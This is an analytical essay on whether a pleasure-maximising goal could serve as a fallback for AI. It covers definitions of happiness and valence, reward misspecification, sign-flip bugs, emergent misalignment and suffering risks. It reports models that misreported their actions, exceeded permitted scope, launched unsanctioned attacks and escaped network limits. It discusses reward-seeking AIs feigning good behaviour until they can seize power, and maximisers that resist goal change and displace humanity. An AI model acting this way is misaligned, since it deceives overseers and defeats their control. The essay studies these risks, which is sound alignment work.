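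In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) identify a deeper problem, that rewards have no natural zero. Suppose an agent plays a game with a fixed number of rounds and gets 1 for winning a round and 0 for losing. If its designers add 1,000 to every reward, it gets 1,001 or 1,000, and if they subtract 1,000, it gets −999 or −1,000. The best way to play is the same in all three cases. But if reward were pleasure, the agent would be mildly content in the first case, ecstatic in the second and in agony in the third. To maximise pleasure, an AI would only need to add a large constant to every reward, without changing how the agents behave.

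### Doing better than expected

Daswani and Leike propose to measure an agent's happiness by how much better things are going than it expected:

happiness = *r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(present state).

Here *r* is the reward that the agent has just received, *V* is its estimate of the rewards still to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this quantity the temporal-difference error. Many learning algorithms use it to correct their predictions, and dopamine activity in parts of the mammalian brain is closely connected with it.

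In one of their examples, Mary is enjoying an unexpected free drink on a budget flight when she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small gain, but the news lowers her expectations by far more, so on balance she is unhappy. If she had expected a crash all along, the announcement would have barely changed her expectations, and the drink would have left her happy.

This definition has a zero point. If designers add a constant *d* to every reward, an agent that has adjusted to the change expects *d*/(1 − γ) more in total. Its happiness changes by

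*d* + γ*d*/(1 − γ) − *d*/(1 − γ) = 0.

This measure of happiness still has no unit. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the agent ten times as happy by the formula without changing what it does. Daswani and Leike accept that only the sign is comparable between agents, so we can tell that one is happy and another unhappy, but not which of two happy agents is happier. They suggest that agent A could judge B's experiences against A's own expectations. But A might then conclude that B is happier while B concludes that A is, and the formula for W needs a single answer.

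A maximiser could exploit the definition through the agent's expectations. Take an agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9. The rewards to come are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent knows this, its happiness is

1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

If something keeps it expecting nothing, however often it is rewarded, its happiness is

1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1

at every step. If it always expects −1,000, its happiness rises to 1 − 900 + 1,000 = 101. By this measure, the ideal inhabitant of the universe is a mind that permanently expects disaster and never learns otherwise.

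Daswani and Leike point out that an agent with fixed pessimism would be constantly happy but would not do anything sensible. This is a good reason not to build a useful robot that way, but a pleasure maximiser doesn't need its minds to be useful. We could require the minds to learn properly. However, Daswani and Leike also prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, so the maximiser would have to keep surprising its minds. The easiest way might be to wipe their memories and let them start learning again.

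The human evidence doesn't settle whether the formula is right. Daswani and Leike used data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people each made 30 choices between a certain reward and a gamble, rating their happiness every two or three rounds. The formula's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average. A model that equated happiness with accumulated reward did about as well, at 0.59. Participants could expect to win almost nothing on average, so being rewarded was nearly the same as doing better than expected.

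Daswani and Leike equate pleasure with reward, treat happiness as something different, and deliberately ignore whether either is conscious. An agent could therefore have a positive happiness score and feel nothing, which gives hedonists a further reason for caution.

### Valence as structure

Michael Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), hopes to find one definition of pleasure that applies to every conscious system. In *Principia Qualia* (2017), an extract from his 2016 book, he promises a rigorous and relatively simple hypothesis about valence. He builds on integrated information theory, neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's attempt to describe conscious experience mathematically. Johnson thinks the theory's details may be wrong but its aim is right. A mathematical object that represented everything about an experience would also have to represent how pleasant the experience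 is.

His answer, summarised in QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, is that the symmetry of this object determines the valence. In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves something as it was, such as a quarter turn of a square. Johnson's evidence is mostly suggestive. For example, pleasant music tends to have an elegant geometrical structure, and people use "dissonance" as a rough synonym for pain.

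If the theory were correct, it could apply to brains, animals and computers alike. In 2015, Johnson listed several ways research on valence might help with AI. An exact definition of pleasure might make human values easier to specify. It could also provide "makeshift utility functions", or stopgap goals, for AI systems modelled closely on brains, including computer copies of particular people. A more modest idea was a sanity check, in which people would ask an AI how its plan would affect the pattern that corresponds to happiness. If the plan would greatly reduce that pattern, it is probably bad. A sanity check needs less precision than a goal, because people would use it to reject plans rather than to decide what to fill the universe with. The check suits the nudge version of the fallback better than the other versions.

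A critical review of the book argues that Johnson skips too many steps between physics and experience. If physical symmetry stands in for the symmetry of an experience, then a uniform rock is blissful. Another reader couldn't think of any interesting symmetry in a brain, since swapping its front and back would connect the wrong neurons. Johnson has replied to the review that symmetry often appears at several scales at once. His theory concerns the object that represents the experience, which need not share the brain's symmetries. But nobody knows how to calculate that object for a real brain, so the theory can't currently give a value of *v* for anyone.

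Johnson himself also noticed that trying to maximise symmetry very quickly lowers Φ (phi), which integrated information theory uses to measure how conscious a system is. A machine that maximised symmetry alone might therefore produce perfect order but almost no conscious beings to enjoy it. A machine could also exploit Φ as a test for minds, because the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has shown that simple networks called expander graphs can have a much higher Φ than a human brain. Johnson says that he no longer treats hedonistic utilitarianism as a practical ethics and that he studies valence mainly for the sake of knowledge.

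### Valence as function

Most philosophical work on valence is about what pain does. On one account, pain is a perception that represents a bodily disturbance as bad. On another, it is a kind of command, such as "stop putting weight on that ankle". Functionalists, who explain mental states by their causes and effects, can apply accounts like these to machines, since a computer can have states with the same causes and effects.

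In 2021, one writer tried to turn this into a condition that engineers could check. Evolution gave humans instincts such as a fear of bears, but those instincts can't specify which tree to hide behind. The brain's planning system has to work that out, and the inherited warning can't reach it in words because people learn language during their lives. The writer proposed that the older, instinctive system uses pain and pleasure to pass its evaluations to the planner. Training might produce the same arrangement in an AI if the network learned to plan for itself.

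The author put the chance that AI systems of 2021 already had valenced experience at about 2%, and the chance of any such experience in AI by 2030 at about 25%. They later withdrew the theory in its original form, and now regard this arrangement as necessary for valence but not sufficient. It is therefore useful for ruling systems out but much less useful as a goal, because a maximiser that treated it as sufficient would build the smallest planner that could receive a "good" verdict and repeat that verdict forever.

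A thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Carruthers shows why this might not be enough. He imagines an agent called Phenumb, who is conscious and has rich visual experiences, but feels no satisfaction when he gets what he wants and no disappointment when he fails. If Phenumb is possible, a system can pursue goals, register success and be conscious without any pleasure. A functionalist can reply that Phenumb must lack some other function that ordinary people have, but would need to specify that function before a programmer could use the definition.

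### Hedonium's semantic problem

Even with the right functions, a stripped-down mind might be too simple for its states to mean anything. *Hedonium's semantic problem* (Armstrong, 2015) starts with a deliberately naive program that has a counter called "My_happiness" set to its maximum and endlessly repeats "I have ultimate happiness!" If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the program would run exactly as before, but anyone who judged it by its words would have to say that the happiest possible universe had become the most miserable one. A change in English can't hurt the program, so its words are not evidence of pleasure.

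According to Armstrong, the problem is that the program's symbols aren't connected to anything. He compares Napoleon, and simulations of him that can test their predictions against a real or virtual battlefield, with a brain that forms by chance and goes through the same states as Napoleon's. The accidental brain's thoughts look like thoughts about a battle, but there is no battle around it and its predictions are worthless. Armstrong thinks only Napoleon and those simulations have symbols with real meaning.

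Armstrong then asks what hedonium would need for its happiness to be unmistakable. If its happy experience involves a memory, an outside analyst should be able to identify that memory even if the programmers had labelled it "spatula", so the program must really store, retrieve and use experiences. If the experience also involves looking forward to something, the program needs expectations that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which a short loop that repeats forever can't have because it is either always right or always wrong. As one adds the missing parts, hedonium becomes a population of extremely happy agents who explore, learn and interact. Armstrong would probably not object to that world, though he doubts that "hedonium" is the right word for it.

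One reader replied that Armstrong had confused two questions, what makes a thought meaningful and what makes an experience feel good. This is a fair objection, since someone who has lost an arm can feel pain that seems to come from the missing hand, even though the hand it represents no longer exists. The same reader suggested that an animal's mind could probably be as happy as a human's, in which case the need for complexity would only limit how densely a maximiser could pack its pleasure. Armstrong answered that the minimum complexity needed is probably above the human level, since a mind also needs a sufficiently complex environment.

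His argument implies that hedonium would take more energy to produce, but it doesn't rule out a pleasure maximiser. The earlier comparison between a star that supports 10 billion people and a star whose whole output goes to producing good experiences was already based on minds that use as much energy as human brains. Even if every happy mind needed a thousand times that much energy, the second star would support about 2 × 10¹² times as much happiness as 10 billion people have.

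One of Armstrong's readers suggested, more simply, that people can specify something they don't understand by pointing to an example and copying every detail that might matter. A cautious designer could tell the machine to count only human brains, or exact simulations of them, in states that people already recognise as happy. This avoids the switch, the smiley faces and the happy rock. It also gives up most of the efficiency that makes hedonium attractive to utilitarians, though people who want a fallback may not mind.

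### Could we measure it in a language model?

Daswani and Leike relied on intuition in 2015 partly because artificial learning agents couldn't say how happy they were. Language models can, but their reports are weak evidence because the models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings. We should expect them to describe pleasure convincingly whether or not they feel any. Armstrong's program is an extreme case of the same problem.

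An experimenter could study choices instead, for example by letting a model pick between tasks and checking whether it gives up points to avoid some of them. Consistent choices would show that the model has something like preferences. They would rank the options, and perhaps give a ratio between two of them, but they wouldn't set a zero point. They also wouldn't show whether anything feels good or bad to the model, since even a chess program consistently avoids losing its queen.

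Researchers could also search inside the network for activity that rises with good events and falls with bad ones, then raise it artificially to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This would be better evidence than the model's words alone, because it would test what the activity causes. But to continue a story, a model has to represent the characters' emotions. A pattern that represents "this character is delighted" could pass the same tests without the model being delighted. A maximiser that defined pleasure as this pattern would look for the smallest network that contained it.

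### Other kinds of welfare

A welfare-maximising AI could aim for several goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. This would protect more of what people care about, but each good needs its own definition and creates its own loophole. For example, two tiny programs that exchange friendly greetings forever might count as friends. The designer also has to decide how to combine the goods. If the machine simply adds them up, and a unit of pleasure takes a thousandth as much energy as an equally weighted unit of friendship, it will produce only pleasure. Forethought discusses multiplying the goods together, which would prevent this but make any error in the definition of friendship more serious.

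We can often find out what someone wants without knowing what they feel, so satisfied preferences look easier to define than pleasure. But a paperclip maximiser also has preferences, and a universe of paperclips satisfies them very well. If only human preferences count, an AI told to satisfy them can change them. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that rewiring people to be fully satisfied by lying quietly on the ground would probably be easier than building a utopia for people as they are. Rewiring would also remove inconsistent preferences and conflicts between people, as when two candidates both want to win the same election.

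Designers could tell the machine to count only the preferences people had before it started. It would then have to resolve inconsistencies in those preferences, compare the strength of different people's wishes and decide how to treat wishes that rest on mistakes. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend research into ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. Ideal preferences are very close to human volition, the target the fallback was supposed to replace.

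## Would the AI really pursue pleasure, and what if it missed?

Even if researchers had a definition of pleasure with no loopholes, they could not simply insert it into present AI systems, which have no place to enter a utility function. Developers train these systems by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. If a system has a goal after training, that goal is a product of the training, and nobody can yet identify it from the numbers with confidence.

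An early OpenAI experiment shows how this works. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a language model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the happiest. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the researchers then trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. Nobody gave either network a definition of happiness. People also often disagreed about which continuation was happiest. Two labellers agreed 38% of the time and two of the researchers 62%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

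The same team trained another model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but hadn't mentioned copying. They concluded that the labellers had judged something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

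A pleasure goal could go wrong in the same way. An AI that cares about pleasure and an AI that cares about getting good marks would both do whatever gets good marks during training, so developers can't tell from the marks alone which one they have built. The difference might appear only once the AI is powerful, as with Hibbard's smile-seeking machine.

### The shared-difficulty objection

To build an AI that follows human volition, developers have to specify that goal and then get the AI to pursue it. Choosing pleasure as the goal instead makes the specification shorter but may not make the second step any easier. If most projects would fail at that step, the fallback adds little safety, and a group that could get an AI to pursue pleasure could perhaps get it to pursue something better.

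Suppose developers have a 10% chance of learning to instil any goal they choose. If they learn this, they have an 80% chance of specifying pleasure well enough and a 40% chance of specifying human volition well enough. Their overall chances are then

pleasure: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

human volition: 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%.

Switching the goal from human volition to pleasure raises the chance of success by four percentage points, to 8%, but it doesn't reduce the 90% chance that the developers never learn to instil a chosen goal. If they instead doubled their chance of learning to instil goals, human volition would also have an 8% chance of success, and success would bring a much better future than pleasure maximisation would.

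The natural reply is that a simpler target is still easier to hit. Yudkowsky's simplified picture of human motivation had 245 components. If training gets each one right with a probability of 99%, and the errors are independent, it gets all 245 right with a probability of

0.99²⁴⁵ ≈ 8.5%,

while it gets a single component right 99% of the time. On these assumptions the advantage of simplicity is enormous, even though the method of training is the same for both goals.

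Whether the reply works depends on where errors come from. If they have a common cause, such as an AI learning to please its labellers instead of what the labellers care about, then one flaw spoils every component, and having fewer components doesn't help. Human volition may also be a single target for the machine. A system with a good model of people could aim at "what these people would want" without storing 245 separate items, just as someone can follow a friend's wishes without a list of them.

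The fallback also requires pleasure to be a simple concept for the network, which isn't the same as having a short formula. A concept that can be defined in one line might have no clear counterpart inside a trained model, while a vague idea such as "being a decent person" might have a very strong one. A small error in the pleasure goal must still leave a fairly pleasant world. Doubling the chance of hitting the target wouldn't make pleasure the better choice if the misses were far worse.

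Finally, there must be no less drastic target that is just as easy. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, think that giving an AI a goal that merely keeps it from causing vast suffering is much easier than aligning it fully with human values. Their examples include asking an AI to buy more time for solving alignment. This supports the general idea that modest goals are easier, but maximising pleasure throughout the universe isn't a modest goal.

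### How reliably can developers instil a goal today?

Recent experience favours the objection. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in the company's own testing. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

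According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had to choose between making the model more persistent and ensuring it did nothing unsafe or unauthorised.

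The earlier GPT-6 Astra showed the same problem when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software the victim relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests. In some runs GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets even after testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for instance because the action seemed harmless. The institute had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it could tell that the scenarios were simulated.

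"Do nothing outside this list" is about as simple as a goal can be. Astra could state the rule and recognise when it applied, but still broke it, so a short specification and a correct understanding of it weren't enough. A defender of the fallback could answer that OpenAI was training for several things at once, while a pleasure maximiser would have no competing aims. But it would need training to make it competent and persistent, and this may be the kind of training that made Astra less likely to keep to limits. OpenAI doesn't yet know the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will investigate it, keep the same base model and use rewards to encourage the right behaviour. OpenAI has also written that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

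Developers can catch some failures. On 20 September 2026, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to train offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A group following the launch-first plan would have no chance to step in after a failure.

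### An AI that maximises its own reward

An AI meant to maximise pleasure could instead take control of the signal that measures how well it is doing and hold it at the maximum. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through implanted wires. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, thinks that systems built purely on reinforcement learning may be more prone to this than systems whose goals refer to the state of the world.

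A reward-seeking AI that could plan ahead might behave well until it could seize power, because people could switch off its reward before then. Bostrom points out that it would also have reasons to settle other galaxies, such as protecting itself and keeping its options open. But it wouldn't use those galaxies' resources to make anyone else happy.

If reward is pleasure, an AI that maximised only its own reward would leave the universe with one ecstatic machine, which is worth far less than a galaxy of hedonium. On Daswani and Leike's measure, even that machine's happiness would fall to zero, because an agent that always gets the same reward soon learns to expect it.

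Gloor argues that such an outcome could be worse than one produced by a paperclip maximiser. A paperclip maximiser can use all the matter it can get to make paperclips, so it will put resources into research or simulations only if they lead to more paperclips. A wireheading AI needs very little to keep its signal at the maximum. If that takes 1% of its resources, it can use the other 99% to guard the signal, for example by simulating possible enemies in enormous detail, even if each simulation makes it only slightly safer. If the simulated minds can suffer, an AI with an easily satisfied goal may cause more suffering than one whose goal always requires more resources.

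There is some evidence that training a model to chase high scores affects its behaviour more widely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, report that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight. The one model they ran through their main test for malicious behaviour scored 0%, so developers relying on that test would have seen nothing wrong.

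### Happiness with nobody there to feel it

An AI could also learn to produce the outward signs of pleasure. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces were a thought experiment, but a model that OpenAI trained in 2019 to write happy text did something similar on a tiny scale, learning to write about smiles because they earned high ratings. The researchers printed three of its continuations, chosen at random, for a passage in which three people walk up to a constable at a police station. The constable smiles in all three, and in one he also waves them in with twinkling eyes.

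This was a good result for a model that writes stories. But the marks came from a reward model that predicted the labellers' choices, and those choices reflected how happy a text seemed to them. A text can seem happy even if nobody feels anything. A more powerful system could learn the wrong goal at any of these steps. Earlier, the researchers had used an automatic classifier of positive reviews to supply the reward. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained with the classifier in 77% of cases, so even two proxies for happy writing led to noticeably different behaviour.

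A universe of convincing but empty happiness would be worth about as much as a universe of paperclips. If people would have got paperclips anyway, they lose little beyond the wasted effort. But missing in this way is a disaster if they could have waited, or if the ordinary unaligned AI would have created something of value.

### A goal and its opposite

The worst miss would be an AI that pursues the opposite of its intended goal. To avoid this, Yudkowsky says in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that designers should keep an AI's design far away from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. He calls the risk of such a fate a hyperexistential risk, and it covers any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

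Suppose an AI contains an exact description, V, of everything people value. If it maximises V, it creates a wonderful future. A single minus sign would make it maximise −V instead and create the worst future V can describe. A programming mistake or a damaged bit of memory might be enough to cause this. An enemy could also exploit V, because the most effective threat against the machine is the outcome with the lowest V.

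Designers can't separate an AI from ordinary disasters in this way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. They can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator, which we trust to add 17 and 17 and get 34 even though a very similar machine would get −34. But most simple goals lead only to death when they go wrong. To create a hell, an AI has to pick out particular, very bad states of the world, and designers may be able to withhold the information it needs to find them.

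A pleasure goal gives the AI exactly this information. Reversing the sum of pleasure minus pain gives

−Σᵢ ∫ (pᵢ − qᵢ) dt = Σᵢ ∫ (qᵢ − pᵢ) dt,

and a machine that maximises the right-hand side fills the universe with dolorium. If Shulman's guess that H = D is right, this is as bad as the intended outcome is good. A reversed paperclip maximiser would only make sure that there were no paperclips. A reversed version of human volition could also be a hell, so pleasure isn't uniquely dangerous in this respect. But the fallback is meant to replace an ordinary unaligned AI, and in most cases reversing that AI's goal wouldn't produce anything worse than death.

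If the formula were Σᵢ ∫ pᵢ dt alone, with pain left out, a reversed machine would aim for a universe with no pleasure, since pleasure can't be less than zero. It could achieve this by killing everyone. But a machine that works as intended would ignore pain. Suppose one plan yields 100 units of pleasure and 90 of pain, and another yields 95 of pleasure and no pain. The full formula scores them 10 and 95, so the machine would choose the second plan. With the pleasure-only formula, the scores are 100 and 95, so the machine would choose the first.

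Leaving out pain may not even provide the protection. The AI still has to measure how good each experience feels, and the simplest way is to score its valence, *v*, on a scale from bad to good and count only the positive part, max(*v*, 0). If an error reverses the measurement itself, the AI will maximise max(−*v*, 0), which is pain. A reader raised a more general difficulty in a comment on the Arbital page, arguing that value is mostly relative. To find out whether people value being free of pain, a learner has to compare it with being in pain, so it seems bound to learn about both.

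Yudkowsky considers adding a harmless bait. The AI would maximise U = V + B, where B makes the appearance of a certain meaningless string of characters on paper the worst possible event. If an error made the AI minimise U instead, it would fill the universe with paper bearing that string, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But he thinks the bait wouldn't last, because the AI would notice that the only thing likely to cause the event is the AI's own description of it as terrible, and so would have a reason to leave B out of its successors. He suggests choosing an event that would happen now and then anyway, and making it only slightly bad, so that the AI puts little effort into preventing it. The bait also fails if the error reverses V but not B.

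A participant in an online discussion suggested a neater trick, which is to have the AI maximise X × U, where U runs from 0 to 1 and X is a trivial switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. The highest possible value is 1 × 1 = 1, and the lowest is −1 × 1 = −1. Both require U = 1, so an AI that minimised the product by mistake would build the same good world but set X to −1. This works if the sign flips in the final product, but not if it flips in the valence measurement that U depends on, because the AI would then give the highest U to the most painful world.

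Yudkowsky's preferred solution for early systems is to leave out full human values. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators hadn't approved, and people labelling examples for it would use the same label, "bad", for death and for everything worse. Reversing its goal would then not direct it towards anything worse than death. A commenter objected that such an AI would treat letting everyone die and letting everyone suffer forever as equally bad, even if it had to choose between them. This is a real drawback, but such a choice seems much less likely than a software error. This solution wouldn't work for a pleasure maximiser, which has to distinguish mild discomfort from agony to do its job.

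### The day the sign flipped

The standard real example is a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which the researchers, while tidying up their code, introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language. The model therefore kept writing natural language while training pushed it towards the lowest possible ratings. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it had to continue.

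The mathematics shows how completely such a model can change. With correct signs, the ideal model picks a continuation *y* with a probability proportional to

ρ(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where ρ(*y*) is its probability in ordinary language, *r*(*y*) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Take two continuations that are equally likely in ordinary language, a happy one with a reward of 1 and a nasty one with a reward of −1, and let β be 0.5. The weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so the model picks the happy one about 98% of the time. With *r* reversed, it picks the nasty one about 98% of the time, and its English is just as good.

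The researchers slept through this and discovered it only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a faulty training run, just as Toyota workers can pull a cord to stop the production line. The episode harmed nobody, but it illustrates Yudkowsky's worry well, because people had told the system what they least wanted and one bug turned that into its target.

Some participants in the discussion that produced the switch trick thought developers could not overlook a model doing the exact opposite of what they wanted, and that most reversed signs would just break the AI. For instance, if the sign of its bonus for trying new strategies flipped, it would stop exploring and never become dangerous. Others worried more about errors after launch, such as a programmer changing the meaning of a setting in a database from which the AI is still learning. An AI that was already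 clever when the error occurred might also hide it. Careful testing probably removes most of the risk, but a group racing to launch first has less time to test.

### Emergent misalignment

Reversing a sign is a simple bug in a system with a clear reward. Since 2025, researchers have found that trained models can also turn malicious without any bug. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o (trained them a little further) on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this didn't happen when the code was secure, or when the insecure code had an educational framing, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered as well as its content.

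Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect in many other settings. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They tested the models on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers produced misaligned models in every field, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, and training on correct answers did not.

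A model can also become misaligned when only some of its training examples are bad. With 6,000 examples in total, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, or 75% of the code answers. It also appeared when the researchers gave a reasoning model, o3-mini, no examples of bad answers and only rewarded it for producing them. They suspect that the training brings out something the model already contains, because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer.

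To find out what that was, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features (patterns of activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts), they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen, and then the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most important one, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding more of it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, while subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. They think that a model learns many characters from human writing, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

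Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four models whose weights are public. Changing a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and what they call harmful agency.

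In these models, then, good and bad behaviour can lie in opposite directions along a single line, much as V and −V do in Yudkowsky's argument. But pushing GPT-4o towards the toxic persona makes it talk like a comically evil character, which is very different from methodically maximising suffering. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

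The experiments also bear on the claim that pleasure is an easier target. If training works largely by strengthening characters that a model has already learned, a goal is easier to teach when it belongs to a familiar character, and it hardly matters how briefly the goal can be defined. Human writing is full of kind, sensible people but has very few beings who would dismantle a planet to make more pleasure, and most of those are probably villains. Training a model to put pleasure above everything people ask for might therefore strengthen a villainous character, while training it to be decent might be easier and safer. This is a guess, but researchers could test it on a small model.

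However, nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour the idea of characters explains. According to the theory known as *persona selection*, later training picks out and refines one of the characters a model has learned. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict how coherent that character will be, or whether it explains everything the model does. The fallback needs an AI that pursues one goal forever, and an inconsistent character would make that less likely.

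### Suffering from a goal that is right, wrong or nearly right

Lukas Gloor, whose main concern is to prevent suffering, sorts AI outcomes that involve suffering into three types, which differ in how much control the builders had. A pleasure-maximising AI could lead to any of the three.

Gloor uses the term **controlled AI gone bad** for cases where the builders instil exactly the goal they want, but the goal is a bad one. They might want to punish sinners, or care only about humans and ignore other minds that can suffer. They might give every living person a galaxy with no rules about what happens there. Gloor also includes an AI that maximises happiness minus suffering and makes no effort to cooperate with people who have other values, which is what the fallback would produce if it worked as planned.

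Such an AI would prefer not to cause suffering, but it would cause some if avoiding it cost too much pleasure. It would need workers, factories and research programs to spread through space, and some of these might be able to feel pain. Evolution has produced many animals that feel pain, which is weak evidence that pain is an easy way to guide behaviour. Suppose the AI can create 1,000 units of pleasure with workers who suffer 50 units of pain. Safer methods would reduce the pain to 5 but use up 15% of the pleasure, a figure Gloor gives as a rough upper limit. The totals are

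1,000 − 50 = 950 and 850 − 5 = 845,

so the AI lets the workers suffer. Sotala and Gloor add that delay is expensive too. Bostrom has estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Spending a single day on designing painless workers would then cost 86,400 times as much, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ lives, and an AI that took the estimate literally wouldn't wait.

An **uncontrolled AI** has a goal that its builders never intended. It might create suffering workers for the same reasons, simulate the whole of evolution to learn about aliens, or fight other AIs over resources. A failed pleasure maximiser that pursued only its own reward, or tiny smiley faces, would be an uncontrolled AI and would have no reason to limit the suffering.

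A **near miss** happens when careful builders almost succeed. In Gloor's main example, an AI tries to create human-like beings in good conditions, but a mistake makes the conditions bad for them, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with these miserable creatures. A pleasure maximiser could do this even if the sign of its goal were not reversed. If its builders set the zero point of valence too low, it might create vast numbers of minds that it counts as happy but that are in constant mild pain, which a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to do.

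Gloor thinks that near misses may involve more suffering than outcomes with uncontrolled AI, and he recommends working on safety measures that make the worst near misses less likely. One participant in the online discussion about sign errors was less worried, arguing that nobody gets close to human values by luck, so an AI that came close would have to be one that keeps learning from people and would therefore correct its remaining mistakes. This argument is reasonable for an AI aimed at human volition, but it doesn't apply to a pleasure maximiser with a fixed goal. The nudge version of the fallback may be the most vulnerable to near misses, since it asks developers who know that they can't control their AI to make it care about what allows a near miss to be worse than extinction.

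## What would happen to humanity if it worked?

Even if the builders defined pleasure correctly, training instilled the goal, and no error reversed it, humanity would probably still die out. The machine would give human pleasure the same weight as any other pleasure, but it could produce far more pleasure with the matter and energy that people use.

### From launch to hedonium

A new maximiser would first make itself secure. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) sets out the standard theory that a very capable AI will protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources whatever its final goal is, because these help with almost any goal. It would also protect its goal from change, as Yitz expected. If people begged it to respect their wishes, it would do so only when that led to more pleasure.

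It would then need energy, most of which is not on Earth. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much as reaches this planet, and other stars could supply more. While it gathered energy, the machine would look for the physical arrangement that yields the most pleasure per joule. It might study people closely at this stage, because brains are the only source of pleasure that we know of. But once it had a better design, it could copy it onto any hardware it built, and running a human brain would waste energy.

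To a pleasure-maximising AI, leaving Earth to humans would waste sunlight that could power other minds. At the 20 watts a human brain uses, the sunlight that reaches Earth could run about 10¹⁶ minds. That is more than a million for each of the roughly eight billion people now alive, even if the AI never finds a design more efficient than the brain. It would consider farms, forests and oceans just as wasteful.

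*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) lists several ways in which an AI with roughly utilitarian values might kill everyone. It might ignore us and use up what we need to live, causing us to starve. It might use our bodies as raw material or fuel, or kill us to stop us from interfering.

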